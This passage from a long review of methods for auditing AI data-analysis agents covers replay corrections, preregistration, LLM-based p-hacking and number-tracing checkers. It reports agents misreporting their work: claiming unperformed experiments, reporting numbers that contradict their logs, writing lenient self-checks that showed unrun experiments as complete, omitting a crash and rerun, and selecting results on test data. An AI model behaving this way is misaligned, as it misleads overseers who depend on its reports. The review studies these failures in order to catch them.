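| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 58% | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 100% | 7% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 96% | 10% | 35% |

Three of the agents nearly always corrected the p-value but mostly left the correction out of the opening paragraph, so a reader who stopped there would usually have seen only the uncorrected p-value. None of the three ever gave the corrected figure as the finding's p-value.

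Moving the correction to the top would not be enough, because agents correct for the wrong list. A Bonferroni or Holm correction is valid if the analyst fixed the list of tests before seeing the data and the list contains every analysis the analyst might have reported. An agent's own list meets neither condition. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Gunsilius and colleagues observe that this correction erased the finding even though the list was too short to be valid. At least a quarter of the agent's replays chose an analysis that was not among the 26. Across all the replays there were 129 different analyses, and a Bonferroni correction for just 38 would raise the p-value to 1.

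The multiplier depends on how much the results influenced the agent's choice of analysis, not on how many results it saw. Sonnet's 30 looks at the results did not raise its multiplier, because it would have reported the same analysis whatever they showed. An agent that ran only two tests and always reported the smaller p-value would need a multiplier of nearly 2.

Correcting for a list of tests can also discard true effects. In 49 simulated trials with a real effect, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. By its own figures, 30 of the 49 effects remained significant, compared with 39 when the researchers corrected only for selection. Sol rejected some findings with p-values similar to those of findings it kept, so the verdict depended on whether it had made a correction in that run. The researchers' figure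 of 39 is a best case because they calculated it from fresh simulated data without an effect, which nobody analysing a real trial would have.

### Four assumptions

The method assumes that the user wrote the prompt without seeing the data and did not intervene afterward. But many users look at the first result and ask for a different statistical model, or run the agent five times and keep the report they like. The correction doesn't account for the user's selection, because an auditor can rerun only the agent. If a script picked the best of five runs, the auditor could rerun the whole script, which would take five times as much compute.

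The agent's selection also has to be stable, meaning that the multiplier on small subsamples must be at least as large as it would be on the full data. Suppose a rival outcome has a small real effect that the agent can detect among 2,000 participants but not among 200. The rival then influences the original choice but not the replays, so the correction may be too small. More replays would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the subsample multiplier more precise.

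Subsamples should ideally be a small part of the data, so that they resemble fresh datasets and not the dataset that led the agent to its choice. The minimum-wage replays used 150 of 410 restaurants. Gunsilius and colleagues give an upper bound on how much the agent's choices on such subsamples could differ from its choices on fresh data. With their figures, the bound is about 0.7, on a scale where 1 means no limit. Confidence in the minimum-wage result therefore depends on the simulations, which used a tenth of the data at a time.

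Prompts as broad as "find me something interesting" cause a related problem because the agent may have so many possible findings that it rarely chooses the same one twice, as happened in the 19 simulated trials without a match.

Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the script does what the agent says and that replays recognise a match correctly, an assumption about self-reports they call "trust your agent". Small mistakes matter a great deal when matches are rare. In the simulated trials, replays chose the original analysis on 10.1% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others, a ratio of about 33. If replays wrongly declared a match one time in a hundred, the measured rates would be about 11% and 1.3%, and the ratio would fall to about 8, making the agent look less selective than it is. For the minimum-wage study, the researchers had the stronger GPT-6.1-Sol judge the matches made by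 the GPT models and Sonnet, which reduces this risk but still relies on the agents' descriptions.

Finally, the original test must be valid without selection. If a script treats pupils from the same classroom as independent, its p-value is too small even before any selection, and the multiplier will not correct this. The agent must also not choose its standard errors by their effect on the p-value, because the matching step ignores them. This gap is serious because, in the football analyses, the choice of standard errors contributed more to the agents' verdicts than any other fork. The simulations do not test for it, because their codebook told the agent which standard errors to use. An auditor could prevent the problem by specifying the standard-error method in the prompt.

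### Splitting the data or collecting more

A much older remedy is sample splitting. The auditor gives the agent half of the data to explore, then runs the chosen analysis once on the half that the agent has not seen. For the reading club, the agent could explore the data from 100 pupils, and the auditor would test its final script on the other 100. The p-value from the second half is valid however the agent searched the first, and the auditor does not have to rerun the agent or decide whether two analyses match.

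Splitting the data reduces precision, so a test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect in the full sample has about a 51% chance in half of it, and a 99% chance falls to about 86%. The two trials with a real effect roughly match these two cases. When Luna had chosen an outcome that the programme really changed, the replay correction detected the effect 56% and 89% of the time. Replay is therefore slightly more powerful than an even split, and it lets the agent use the full sample to choose its analysis. Whether that is worth 240 extra runs depends on how much data there is. Giving up half is a real loss with 46 countries but not with a million customer records.

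The overseer also has to split the data before the agent starts. Once the report is finished, the overseer can no longer hide half of the data from the agent but can still replay the agent, so replay is most useful for checking finished reports.

New data are better than either if anyone can collect them. Running the agent's analyses on new trials of the same size detected 67.9% of the smaller effects, compared with 49.5% for the replay correction. New data also remove any selection a user added and show whether the finding holds beyond the original sample. But some studies can't get new data from the same period, such as a survey of restaurants in 1992.

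### How long findings about agents last

The rates of 54% to 98% describe four models in late 2026, and such figures go out of date quickly. Owen Queen and James Zou, whom Gunsilius and colleagues cite, report in *The shelf life of LLM findings* (November 2026) that most findings about language models disappear or shrink within 15 months of publication. Four months after Zou and his colleagues published the persona effect on immigration research, it was missing from newer models. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson also says new AI research has "a very short shelf life". The refusals that Asher and colleagues recorded in February may not last either.

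Replay is less exposed to this problem because it measures the agent that produced the report instead of assuming that the agent behaves like earlier ones. But it needs that exact agent, and the agents in these experiments run on models that their vendors host and can withdraw. An overseer who expects to rely on an agent's p-value should therefore run the replays soon after the report arrives. This is less urgent for a model that anyone can download, because the overseer can keep a copy. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) reports that adoption of one such model, the 2019 language model RoBERTa Large, was still at 79% of its peak in 2025.

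## Preregistration for AI analysts

Replaying an agent measures how much its choices depended on the results. Preregistration is meant to prevent that dependence, and it takes far less compute than hundreds of replays. But it works only if the analyst wrote the plan before seeing any results and then followed it.

An editorial in *Neurobiology of Language* explains that researchers submitting a Registered Report send the journal only an introduction and detailed methods. Once reviewers accept these, the journal commits to publishing the results however they turn out. A Registered Report therefore restricts the analyst, as preregistration does, and also stops the journal from selecting papers by their results.

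### The record with human researchers

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared results for the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports. The 96% rate is hard to believe because, even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting an effect would succeed only 80% of the time.

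The gap may overstate the format's effect, because researchers may choose the format for claims they already doubt. *Preregistration in practice* cites two comparisons that mixed Registered Reports with other preregistered studies and found smaller gaps. In one, 64% of preregistered studies had positive results, against 79% of others. In the second, the figures were 48% and 66%.

Ordinary preregistration can require as little as a general notice that a study will take place. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in leading economics journals and checked whether they bunched just past the threshold for significance. Honest testing should not make p-values of 0.049 much more common than p-values of 0.051, so bunching suggests p-hacking.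 Preregistered trials had about as much bunching as the others.

Among results close to the significance threshold, the share that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower in preregistered trials with a full analysis plan than in those without one. Significant results were also 1.38 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones when there was a plan, and 2.09 times as likely when there was not.

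These comparisons don't prove that the plans caused the improvement, since researchers who write detailed plans may be more careful in general. Brodeur and colleagues also counted a trial as preregistered if its registration came before the trial ended, so some researchers may have seen early data. Only 29 articles met the stricter test of registration before the trial began.

Readers also need to know whether researchers kept to their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* examined 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science* and found departures from the plan in 25. Only one study disclosed all of its departures. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, just four papers, 28% of the sample, followed their plans or disclosed every departure. Departing from a plan is not misconduct, and a researcher who finds a flaw in the plan ought to change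 it. But if the report doesn't mention the change, readers will believe the researcher chose the test in advance.

A plan can also be bad from the start. *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* argues that a statistical test is only as informative as the match between the statistical model and the theory, and that there is little reason to expect preregistration to improve either. *Why I like preregistration* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, argues that preregistration makes bad science harder to do, even though it doesn't directly turn bad science into good.

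### What an agent's plan must fix

A team that registers a plan for a new trial cannot have seen the results, because there are none yet. An analysis agent usually receives a finished dataset and can analyse it within minutes. It could fit 100 models, pick one, write a plan for that model and obtain a time stamp before the official run. Even a genuine time stamp would therefore be no evidence that the agent chose the model independently of the result.

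The plan for an agent therefore needs several entries beyond the usual hypothesis, estimand and specification:

| Entry | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Model and exact version | The user tries several models and reports the most favourable. |
| Full prompt | An unreported request to find support changes the verdict. |
| Tools and software | The agent looks up published results online, or changes programming language and gets different numbers. |
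| Number of runs, and how to combine them | The user runs the agent five times and keeps the best report, which can raise a 5% false-positive rate to as much as 25%. |
| Decision rule | The agent picks a rule that its estimates already satisfy. |
| First access to the data | The user or agent sees the results before writing the plan. |

The hardest thing to prove is when the data were first accessed. An overseer can withhold the data from the agent until the plan is time-stamped, then check the execution log to see when the agent first opened the file. But the user, or another agent with a private copy, may have looked at the data earlier. If the dataset is public and well known, even an agent that has never opened the file may have learned the published findings in training. Sample splitting is safer if the overseer has withheld part of the data from everyone.

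### A template from experiments on agents

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template for studies of how AI agents negotiate, reason or make decisions. The agents in those studies are subjects rather than analysts, but most of the template's entries also apply to AI analysts.

In the preregistration, researchers give the exact model identifier, the settings, the limits on length and retries, and every prompt word for word. If they use a model through a vendor, they add the date of access, because vendors can change a model without changing its name. They also state the main outcome, the statistical test, the decision rule and how they will treat refusals and unreadable answers. If another AI system will score the answers, they include its version and prompt.

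Some studies have to adapt as they go, and the template allows this if the plan states the rule in advance, such as making the task easier if agents score below 20% in a pilot. Researchers who claim a finding holds across several models must list all the models beforehand and report the result for each one.

In the template, researchers also report their pilot history, meaning how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results influenced the hypothesis. Vaccaro illustrates the danger with anchoring, people's tendency to shift an estimate towards a number they have just seen. Combining nine models with different prompts, questions and other choices gave 2,430 specifications. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people usually score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that happened to agree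 and present them as a robustness check.

John Horton and colleagues have objected that preregistration offers little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because cost used to discourage researchers from searching for a result they liked. The complaint that researchers can search first and then register the version that worked is harder to answer. The template makes them attest that data collection has not begun, but Vaccaro concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie about this and about the pilot history.

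That attestation needs different wording for an analysis agent, because the data usually exist already. The user would have to attest that no person or agent has analysed them for this question. The vendor's usage records would be better evidence than a signature, though they would not cover runs on someone else's account.

### When a model supplies the data

Researchers also use language models to produce data, for instance by labelling thousands of speeches as left-wing or right-wing. The labels then go into a regression, so the choice of labelling model can affect the conclusion before anyone makes a statistical decision.

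Suppose a larger reading club has 500 members, and an analyst compares their essays with those of 500 other pupils to see which group enjoys reading more. In truth, 200 members and 150 non-members express enjoyment. Model A labels every essay correctly, which gives rates of 40% for members and 30% for non-members. Model B's only mistake is to miss 100 members who praise particular books without saying that they like reading, which gives 20% and 30%. Both differences are statistically significant but in opposite directions, even though model B labelled 90% of the essays correctly.

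In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) use "LLM hacking" for any case where the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not anyone intended it. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The most capable models they tried led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models did so for half.

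By deliberately choosing among the models and a handful of prompt wordings, a researcher could easily produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses without a true effect. In 68.3% of the cases with a true difference, some combination of model and wording gave a significant result in the wrong direction. That figure overstates what changing the model alone could do, because it comes from varying both. But prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that Baumann and colleagues could explain, compared with 8% for the models' labelling performance, so the choice of model probably matters more.

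Using 100 human labels alone led to a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30–40% for human and AI labels combined without a statistical correction. Baumann and colleagues also recommend registering the model and prompt in advance.

### Registering for the next model

Ordinary preregistration doesn't stop a researcher from running a released model before registering the analysis. The researcher can try prompts until one gives the desired labels, register that prompt, and run it again. The second run will probably agree with the first, and readers will mistake it for a successful test of a prediction.

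Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, proposed a remedy in June 2026. The researcher commits to a model that doesn't exist yet:

1. Develop the prompt, settings and statistical analysis on current models.
2. Register them, with a rule that determines which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
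4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

Nobody can tune a prompt against an unreleased model. The protocol also assumes that a prompt that distorts one model's answers will often fail to distort the next one's. The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release. It might name the model families and set a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score and a limit on unreadable answers, and it should cover what happens if a company launches a new family.

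Thomas and colleagues tried the protocol on two questions with known answers. For the first, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews written in 2020, before public chatbots existed, was AI-generated. For the second, models compared 100 pairs of consecutive food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change the diarists' diets, and the second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

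They used 11 configurations, each a combination of prompt and settings. Some were neutral, and others nudged the model, for example by describing the second day as a follow-up when people might choose healthier food. A configuration counted as a "hack" if the share of misleading labels reached a fixed threshold. The tests covered 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, released between August 2025 and May 2026. The table includes two rates calculated from the results they published for each model:

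| | AI-generated reviews | Second day lower in calories |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 0% | 50% |
| Threshold for a hack | 3% | 53% |
| Hacks found | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Chance that any configuration reached the threshold | 12% | 24% |
| Chance that a hack reached it again on the next model | 26% | 27% |

Most of these tests used models that had already been released. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered the experiment, as they recommend, on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, was released six days later. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model, GPT-5.4, failed on Grok. This is consistent with the earlier results but adds little evidence, because it involves only one pair of models.

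In the calorie task, a hack was hardly more likely than any other configuration to work on the next model, so a researcher would have gained almost nothing from searching. In the review task, searching still helped, because a hack was about twice as likely as an average configuration to reach the threshold.

The calorie result is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the 44 hacks may have worked by luck. A model that guessed at random would label the second day as lower in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. That threshold is well below the usual standard for significance, which would need about 59 of 100, and only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%. A lucky result would also disappear if the researcher gave the same model new diaries, so a hack's failure on the next model doesn't show that the change of model mattered. Thomas and colleagues compared a new model with a second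 run of the old one only for data with a real effect.

To test the protocol on real effects, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model detected the difference about as often as a second run of the original model did, so the protocol doesn't seem to reduce statistical power much.

They also considered how a researcher might get around the rules. Registering the hack that worked best on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often before, failed at least 60% of the time. Restricting the eligible models to those from one company lowered the failure rate to 50% in the worst case, though this figure is based on few examples. Waiting for a new model without registering anything gave little protection, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of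 the 11 configurations.

Secret registrations are a bigger threat. If each hack has an independent 27% chance of surviving, a researcher who privately registers five has a 79% chance that at least one survives. The registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and another, OSF, makes plans public after an embargo. Both measures help only if the researcher cannot spread the plans across registries or accounts.

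A researcher who registered on a random day in the study period would have waited only 14.5 days on average for the next eligible model. Some models will be unusable, so the plan needs a rule for when to move on to the next release. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, gave too many invalid answers in the calorie task.

The protocol suits studies that use a model to take measurements, but it helps much less when an agent analyses a fixed table of numbers. If a user has already found a regression with a p-value of 0.03, the next model will get the same p-value from that regression. Committing to an unreleased model could still test whether a new agent chooses that regression without being told to, but the result would still come from data the user has already analysed.

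### A good plan and the wrong code

All of these proposals assume that the agent will follow the plan. The immigration experiment gave reason to doubt this, since Claude Code ran more specifications than it had planned in every run. In September 2026, *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, by Wu, Fu and colleagues, reported a closer comparison of plans and code. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the records of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, and took their reference results from a published study of the same records.

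In nine runs, the agent wrote its own plan and then carried it out. It chose suitable statistical methods in all nine plans, but the two best plans led to the worst results. One of those two specified treating initial vision as a continuous score, in steps of five letters on an eye chart. The code put vision into categories instead, and crashed. The agent fixed the problem, reran the analysis and summarised the new results without mentioning the crash or the rerun.

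The other good plan said to leave the number of eye injections out of the regression, but the code included it, which changed the main hazard ratio from 1.43 to 1.33. Each extra five letters of initial vision therefore appeared to raise the rate of reaching good vision by 33% instead of 43%. The least specific plan led to the most accurate selection of patients. These nine runs show that an overseer can't judge the code by the plan, though they are too few to show that detailed plans make code worse.

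Rerunning an analysis after a crash is legitimate, and nothing suggests that the agent used the rerun to improve its result. But a repair can change the analysis, so a registration should require the agent to report every failed run and what it changed afterwards.

Wu and colleagues also gave the agent a detailed plan written by researchers. The plan mostly corrected the selection of patients, which had left out 184 eyes in seven of the nine earlier runs. The agent still tended to include the number of injections in the regression, although the plan excluded it and explained why. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models reproduce what a plan includes more reliably than they follow an instruction to leave something out. An overseer can catch this error by comparing the regression formula in the code with the plan line by line.

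The reference analysis didn't account for patients with two treated eyes, and some variables violated an assumption of its statistical model. The agents reproduced the first fault and never tested for the second. When Wu and colleagues later asked for diagnostic checks, the agent performed them in 17 of 18 runs. A plan should therefore explicitly require such checks and specify what to do if one fails.

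### Enforcing the rules during the work

Software can check some of these rules while the agent is working. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe Brain Researcher, a system for brain-imaging studies that they released in August 2026. It sits between a language model and the analysis software and checks each step the model proposes against a list of rules before the step runs.

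A researcher can begin with a "commitment card" that fixes the question, the permitted analyses and the criteria for success and failure. The system seals the card with a hash, a short code calculated from the contents, so any later change is detectable. After the analysis, a "claim card" records the conclusion, its scope and the checks it passed or failed. It also gives the claim one of six labels: accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred. For example, if a difference between two groups appears in only some of the permitted analyses, the claim is labeled "qualified" and the card lists the conditions under which it holds.

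Chen and colleagues applied this to the hypothesis that schizophrenia affects connections between brain networks more than connections within them. Brain Researcher ran a multiverse analysis of 480 specifications, which included 24 distinct tests of this claim. Twelve tests supported it, all of which measured connections with ordinary correlations. None of the tests that used the two other measures supported it, so the claim was qualified. Reporting only the overall figure of 50% would have hidden this split.

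The first version of that result was badly wrong. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over and counted every significant difference as support for the hypothesis, even those in the opposite direction, so support looked almost universal. The automated review missed the mistake, much as the AI auditor in the football study had missed errors of direction. A human reviewer found it by reading the code and results. Chen and colleagues then added a rule that compares the direction of each result with the hypothesis, and a warning whenever a general-purpose agent takes over.

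The system was stricter in two other studies. It did not accept a search through 70 combinations of brain and behaviour measures in cocaine users as confirmation. It also blocked a claim about cultural differences in social thinking because each group had six to eight entries, below the recommended minimum of 17.

In all three studies, however, the researchers had written their hypotheses in their own protocols, not in sealed commitment cards. A better test of advance commitment came from a study of TRIBE v2, an AI model that predicts brain responses to sounds, video and language. After an open-ended search, Brain Researcher proposed that the model's later layers represent speech and tool sounds more similarly than its early layers do. The researchers froze that prediction and its analysis before testing new recordings, and the prediction held in 11 of 12 comparisons. Three of four further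 sound collections fitted the pattern, but the corrected test was inconclusive (p = 0.396).

Brain Researcher's clearest gains were in choosing tools. Across 60 tasks and seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it raised the share of correct first choices from 23.3% to 93.6%. The share of claims with a supporting citation that judges could find rose from 4.6% to 22.0%, so more than three-quarters still lacked one. Neither benchmark measures whether a finished analysis supports its conclusion.

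Evidence on that question is limited. In a set of 60 constructed cases, the review system accepted none of the 16 invalid claims and blocked none of the five valid ones. With so few invalid claims, the true rate of accepting them could be as high as 19%. Chen and colleagues also assembled the set after adding the rule about direction, so the results don't show how the earlier system would have performed. They have not measured how often flawed claims get through in ordinary research, or how much of a researcher's time the system takes.

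## 135 papers by AI agents: tracing numbers to their source

Replays, m-values and preregistration all concern how an agent chose its analysis. They assume that the agent's code produced the reported result, but in long projects it often did not. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write 135 scientific papers and found integrity defects in 114 of them.

A team led from Carnegie Mellon University built this benchmark with ten scientists, mostly current or former staff of US national laboratories, and released it in October 2026. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and listed the conditions each follow-up had to meet. The agents received those conditions and the original paper, its code and its data. They had no time limit and had to return a paper,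 its code and the execution logs.

A project like this can involve dozens of experiments, so an agent has more chances to lose track of a result than it would in one regression on one table. The defect rate in short analyses may be much lower.

### What counted as a defect

The judge was an AI system, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra. It examined each paper with its code and logs and answered about 18 yes-or-no questions on integrity, such as whether the reported numbers trace to the logs. It did this four times, and a paper passed a question only if at least three of the four answers were favourable. One failed question was enough to fail the paper. Lee and colleagues sorted the failures into seven kinds:

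| Defect | Papers, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The agent claims work that it did not do | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Results for the baseline, the existing method used for comparison, are wrong | 15 |
| The agent typed results into the code and presented them as computed | 2 |

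A paper can have several of these defects. In the most common ones, the report describes work that the code does not contain, which is roughly the reverse of a silent decision. The pass rule is strict, but relaxing it changes little. If 90% of the questions had been enough to pass, 104 papers would still have failed.

Eleven of GPT-6-Astra's 15 papers passed, as did 6 of GPT-5.6-Sol's and 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's. The other six agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, had no papers that passed. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions.

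The agents had checked their own work, but often badly. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings each, but its launch script covered only one setting. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 projects and found overly lenient self-checks in 58.

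### A second judge

GPT-6-Astra was both the judge and the highest-scoring agent, so its verdicts need an outside check. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to review three anonymous follow-ups to each of their papers, and the judge's verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments on whether a follow-up had met its goal. This is some evidence that the judge does not miss faults, but the comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, so it is a weak test of whether the judge finds faults that are not there. Lee and colleagues also did not ask the scientists directly about integrity.

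Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 mark 30 of the papers again with the same questions. It passed 12 of them, while GPT-6-Astra had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest defects in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in papers by open-weight models, with Anthropic's agents in between. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the sample is too small to show whether it favours them. The figure of 114 therefore depends on the judge, though both judges failed most of the 30 papers.

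### Invented and misattributed numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also reanalysed the 540 original judgments, four for each paper. The failures clustered in questions that compare the paper with the work behind it. The judge gave unfavourable answers to 52% of the questions about whether the code matched the description and 38% of those about tracing numbers to their source, but only 1% of those about hard-coded values. In typical cases, an agent reported 400 rounds of training when its logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when it had run nine.

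An unsupported number may be invented, or it may be misattributed, meaning it is real but comes from a different experiment, measure or run. An agent misattributes a number if it reports that the reading club raised comprehension scores by 3.0 points when 3.0 was the gain on the whole test. An overseer can prevent most misattribution by having a script, rather than the agent, copy each value from the result files into the report. If an agent invents results, however, the overseer has reason to distrust everything else it wrote.

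To find out which is more common, annotators compared 256 numbers from 18 papers with the agents' files. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the result the paper described and found 53 unsupported. They located 47 of those 53 elsewhere in the agents' files and could not find the other 6. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed. In one paper, the agent credited its new method with the baseline's score of 0.9992.

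This split is weaker evidence than it looks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also changed the final digits of real numbers, searched for the altered values, and found 88% of them somewhere in the files. At that rate, about 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers would have turned up even if all 53 had been invented.

Altered values are close to real ones, so they may match more often than invented numbers would. Examples such as the baseline's 0.9992 also look like real misattribution. But annotators traced a few of the 47 only to unrelated lines, a kind of match that an invented number would also produce. In one case, a reported multiplier of 1.57 matched a step's run time of 1.57 seconds.

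### Checking a number against decoys

Because almost any number appears somewhere in the files, finding it there proves very little. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also tests whether the number has the right label. It uses no language model, so it always gives the same answer for the same files:

1. Extract each number from the paper, with the words around it or, in a table, its row and column labels and the caption.
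2. Collect every number in the result files that the agent's code wrote, with its label and file name. The paper, the code and the agent's notes do not count as evidence.
3. Find the entries that round to the reported number, and score each one by the words it shares with the claim.
4. Repeat the search with ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with a slightly different number.
5. Certify the number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

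The score is

shared words / √(words in the claim or the entry × words in the claim)

so an entry with a long, generic label gains little from a chance overlap.

One paper reported that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the agent's files round to 0.8749. The better match is 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38. The program then searches for ten decoys, which are the other values from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of 0.0002. No decoy scores as high, so the program certifies the number. If the files had contained a long list of entropies with the same label, some decoys would have matched equally well, and the match for 0.8749 could have been luck.

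In another paper, an agent reported 0.1000 as the result for one of its models. That value appears 24 times in its files, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the program did not certify the number. The annotators also judged it misattributed.

The word score is the main guard against misattribution, and the decoys guard against coincidental matches. With the word score alone, the program would certify 18.9% of deliberately wrong values. Adding the decoys lowers this to 1.3%, but the program then also certifies fewer of the traceable numbers.

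### A language model as verifier

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then gave the same job to Claude Opus 5.5. They gave the model the annotators' written guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries, and asked whether the number was traceable.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted, of 158 | Unsupported numbers accepted, of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere in the files | 158 | 50 |
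| Checker with word score and decoys | 78 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 | 19 |

The model recovered nearly twice as many traceable numbers as the checker. About 11% of the numbers the model accepted were unsupported, all of them misattributed, compared with 8% for the checker, so a number accepted by either method is about equally likely to be supported. But the model accepted 36% of all the unsupported numbers and the checker only 13%, so the checker is safer for an overseer who mainly wants to stop unsupported numbers.

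The program and the model also work well together. Of 129 numbers that the researchers had not used to tune any method, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. However, the model is not a fully independent check, because it relied on the program to find the three entries.

### Why "not verified" does not mean false

The checker left 126 of the labelled numbers uncertified, but 80 of them were traceable. An overseer who treated every uncertified number as false would have been wrong 63% of the time. Some traceable numbers fail because they appear in a sentence with several other results, so the words shared with the source make up less of the sentence. Others fail because they come from dense tables where neighbouring values have nearly the same label, or because a different log line happens to match better.

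This also complicates comparisons between agents. In 99 of the papers, the checker certified 76% of GPT-6-Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6-Sol's, but 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the OpenAI agents' numbers are more traceable, because of the numbers in the labelled sample that were traceable, the checker found the same share for GPT-5.6-Sol as for the other agents.

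That explanation cannot account for the whole gap. If 92% of certified numbers are correct, as in the labelled sample, then the checker found at least 70% of GPT-6-Astra's traceable numbers, about twice the 35% it is estimated to have found overall. GPT-6-Astra's files must have been easier to match. Clear labels are useful to an overseer, but they are not the same as accurate reporting.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, count confirmed mismatches separately from claims that can't be verified from the records. When they audited a system called InternAgent-1.5 on traffic forecasting, all 11 of its claims about what its code did failed because they were unverifiable, and none was a confirmed mismatch. Reporting only a 100% failure rate would have suggested that the system had misdescribed its code every time.

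### The paper alone, or the paper with its logs

All these checks need the agent's files, but a journal's reviewers usually have only the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how much that matters, using two systems that carry out whole machine-learning projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The systems had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. The researchers had invented the task, so neither system could have met it in training.

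In some runs, the researchers secretly flipped 30% of the labels, so an honest method should have scored no more than about 70%. One paper by Agent Laboratory reported 71%. The code showed that the system had used only part of the data. In another run, it generated its own dataset to save time. Neither paper disclosed these changes.

Luo and colleagues also tested for post-hoc selection, the machine-learning version of p-hacking. Each system runs several experiments, then uses an internal scoring step to choose which to report. That step should ignore results on the test data, which researchers set aside for one final measurement. The team took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They reversed the test results, so that the best experiment had the worst test score, and changed nothing else. A scoring step that ignored test data would have made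 the same choice. Both systems favoured experiments with strong test scores, even when the other results were weak. Replaying an agent on subsamples works on the same principle.

These faults are hard to see in a finished paper. An AI auditor that read only the papers classified them correctly 51% of the time, no better than chance. With the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%.

A well-organised log can raise detection much further, at least for planted errors. In *DiscoveryAgent* (November 2026), Queen, Ciucă and colleagues took 50 claims from each of three agents' projects on classifying variable stars, and falsified 25 of each 50 to make the results look better. They then asked an auditor running GPT-5.6-Sol to find the false ones. The auditor's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines the share of false claims it found with the share of the claims it flagged that were in fact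 false. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would score 0.67.

With only the reports, the auditor scored between 0.14 and 0.32. With the log of DiscoveryAgent, the team's own system, it scored 0.97. It scored lower with the logs of the other two agents, where the evidence was present but scattered. In one project, the researchers had deleted a warning that the agent used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the deletion because the evidence was in separate experiments that were not linked.

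The test probably overstates how well the auditor would catch an agent's own mistakes, because every planted error contradicts something in the log. An agent's own mistake may appear in both the log and the report, leaving no contradiction to detect. Queen and colleagues therefore say their scores measure error detection, not scientific correctness.

### Running the code

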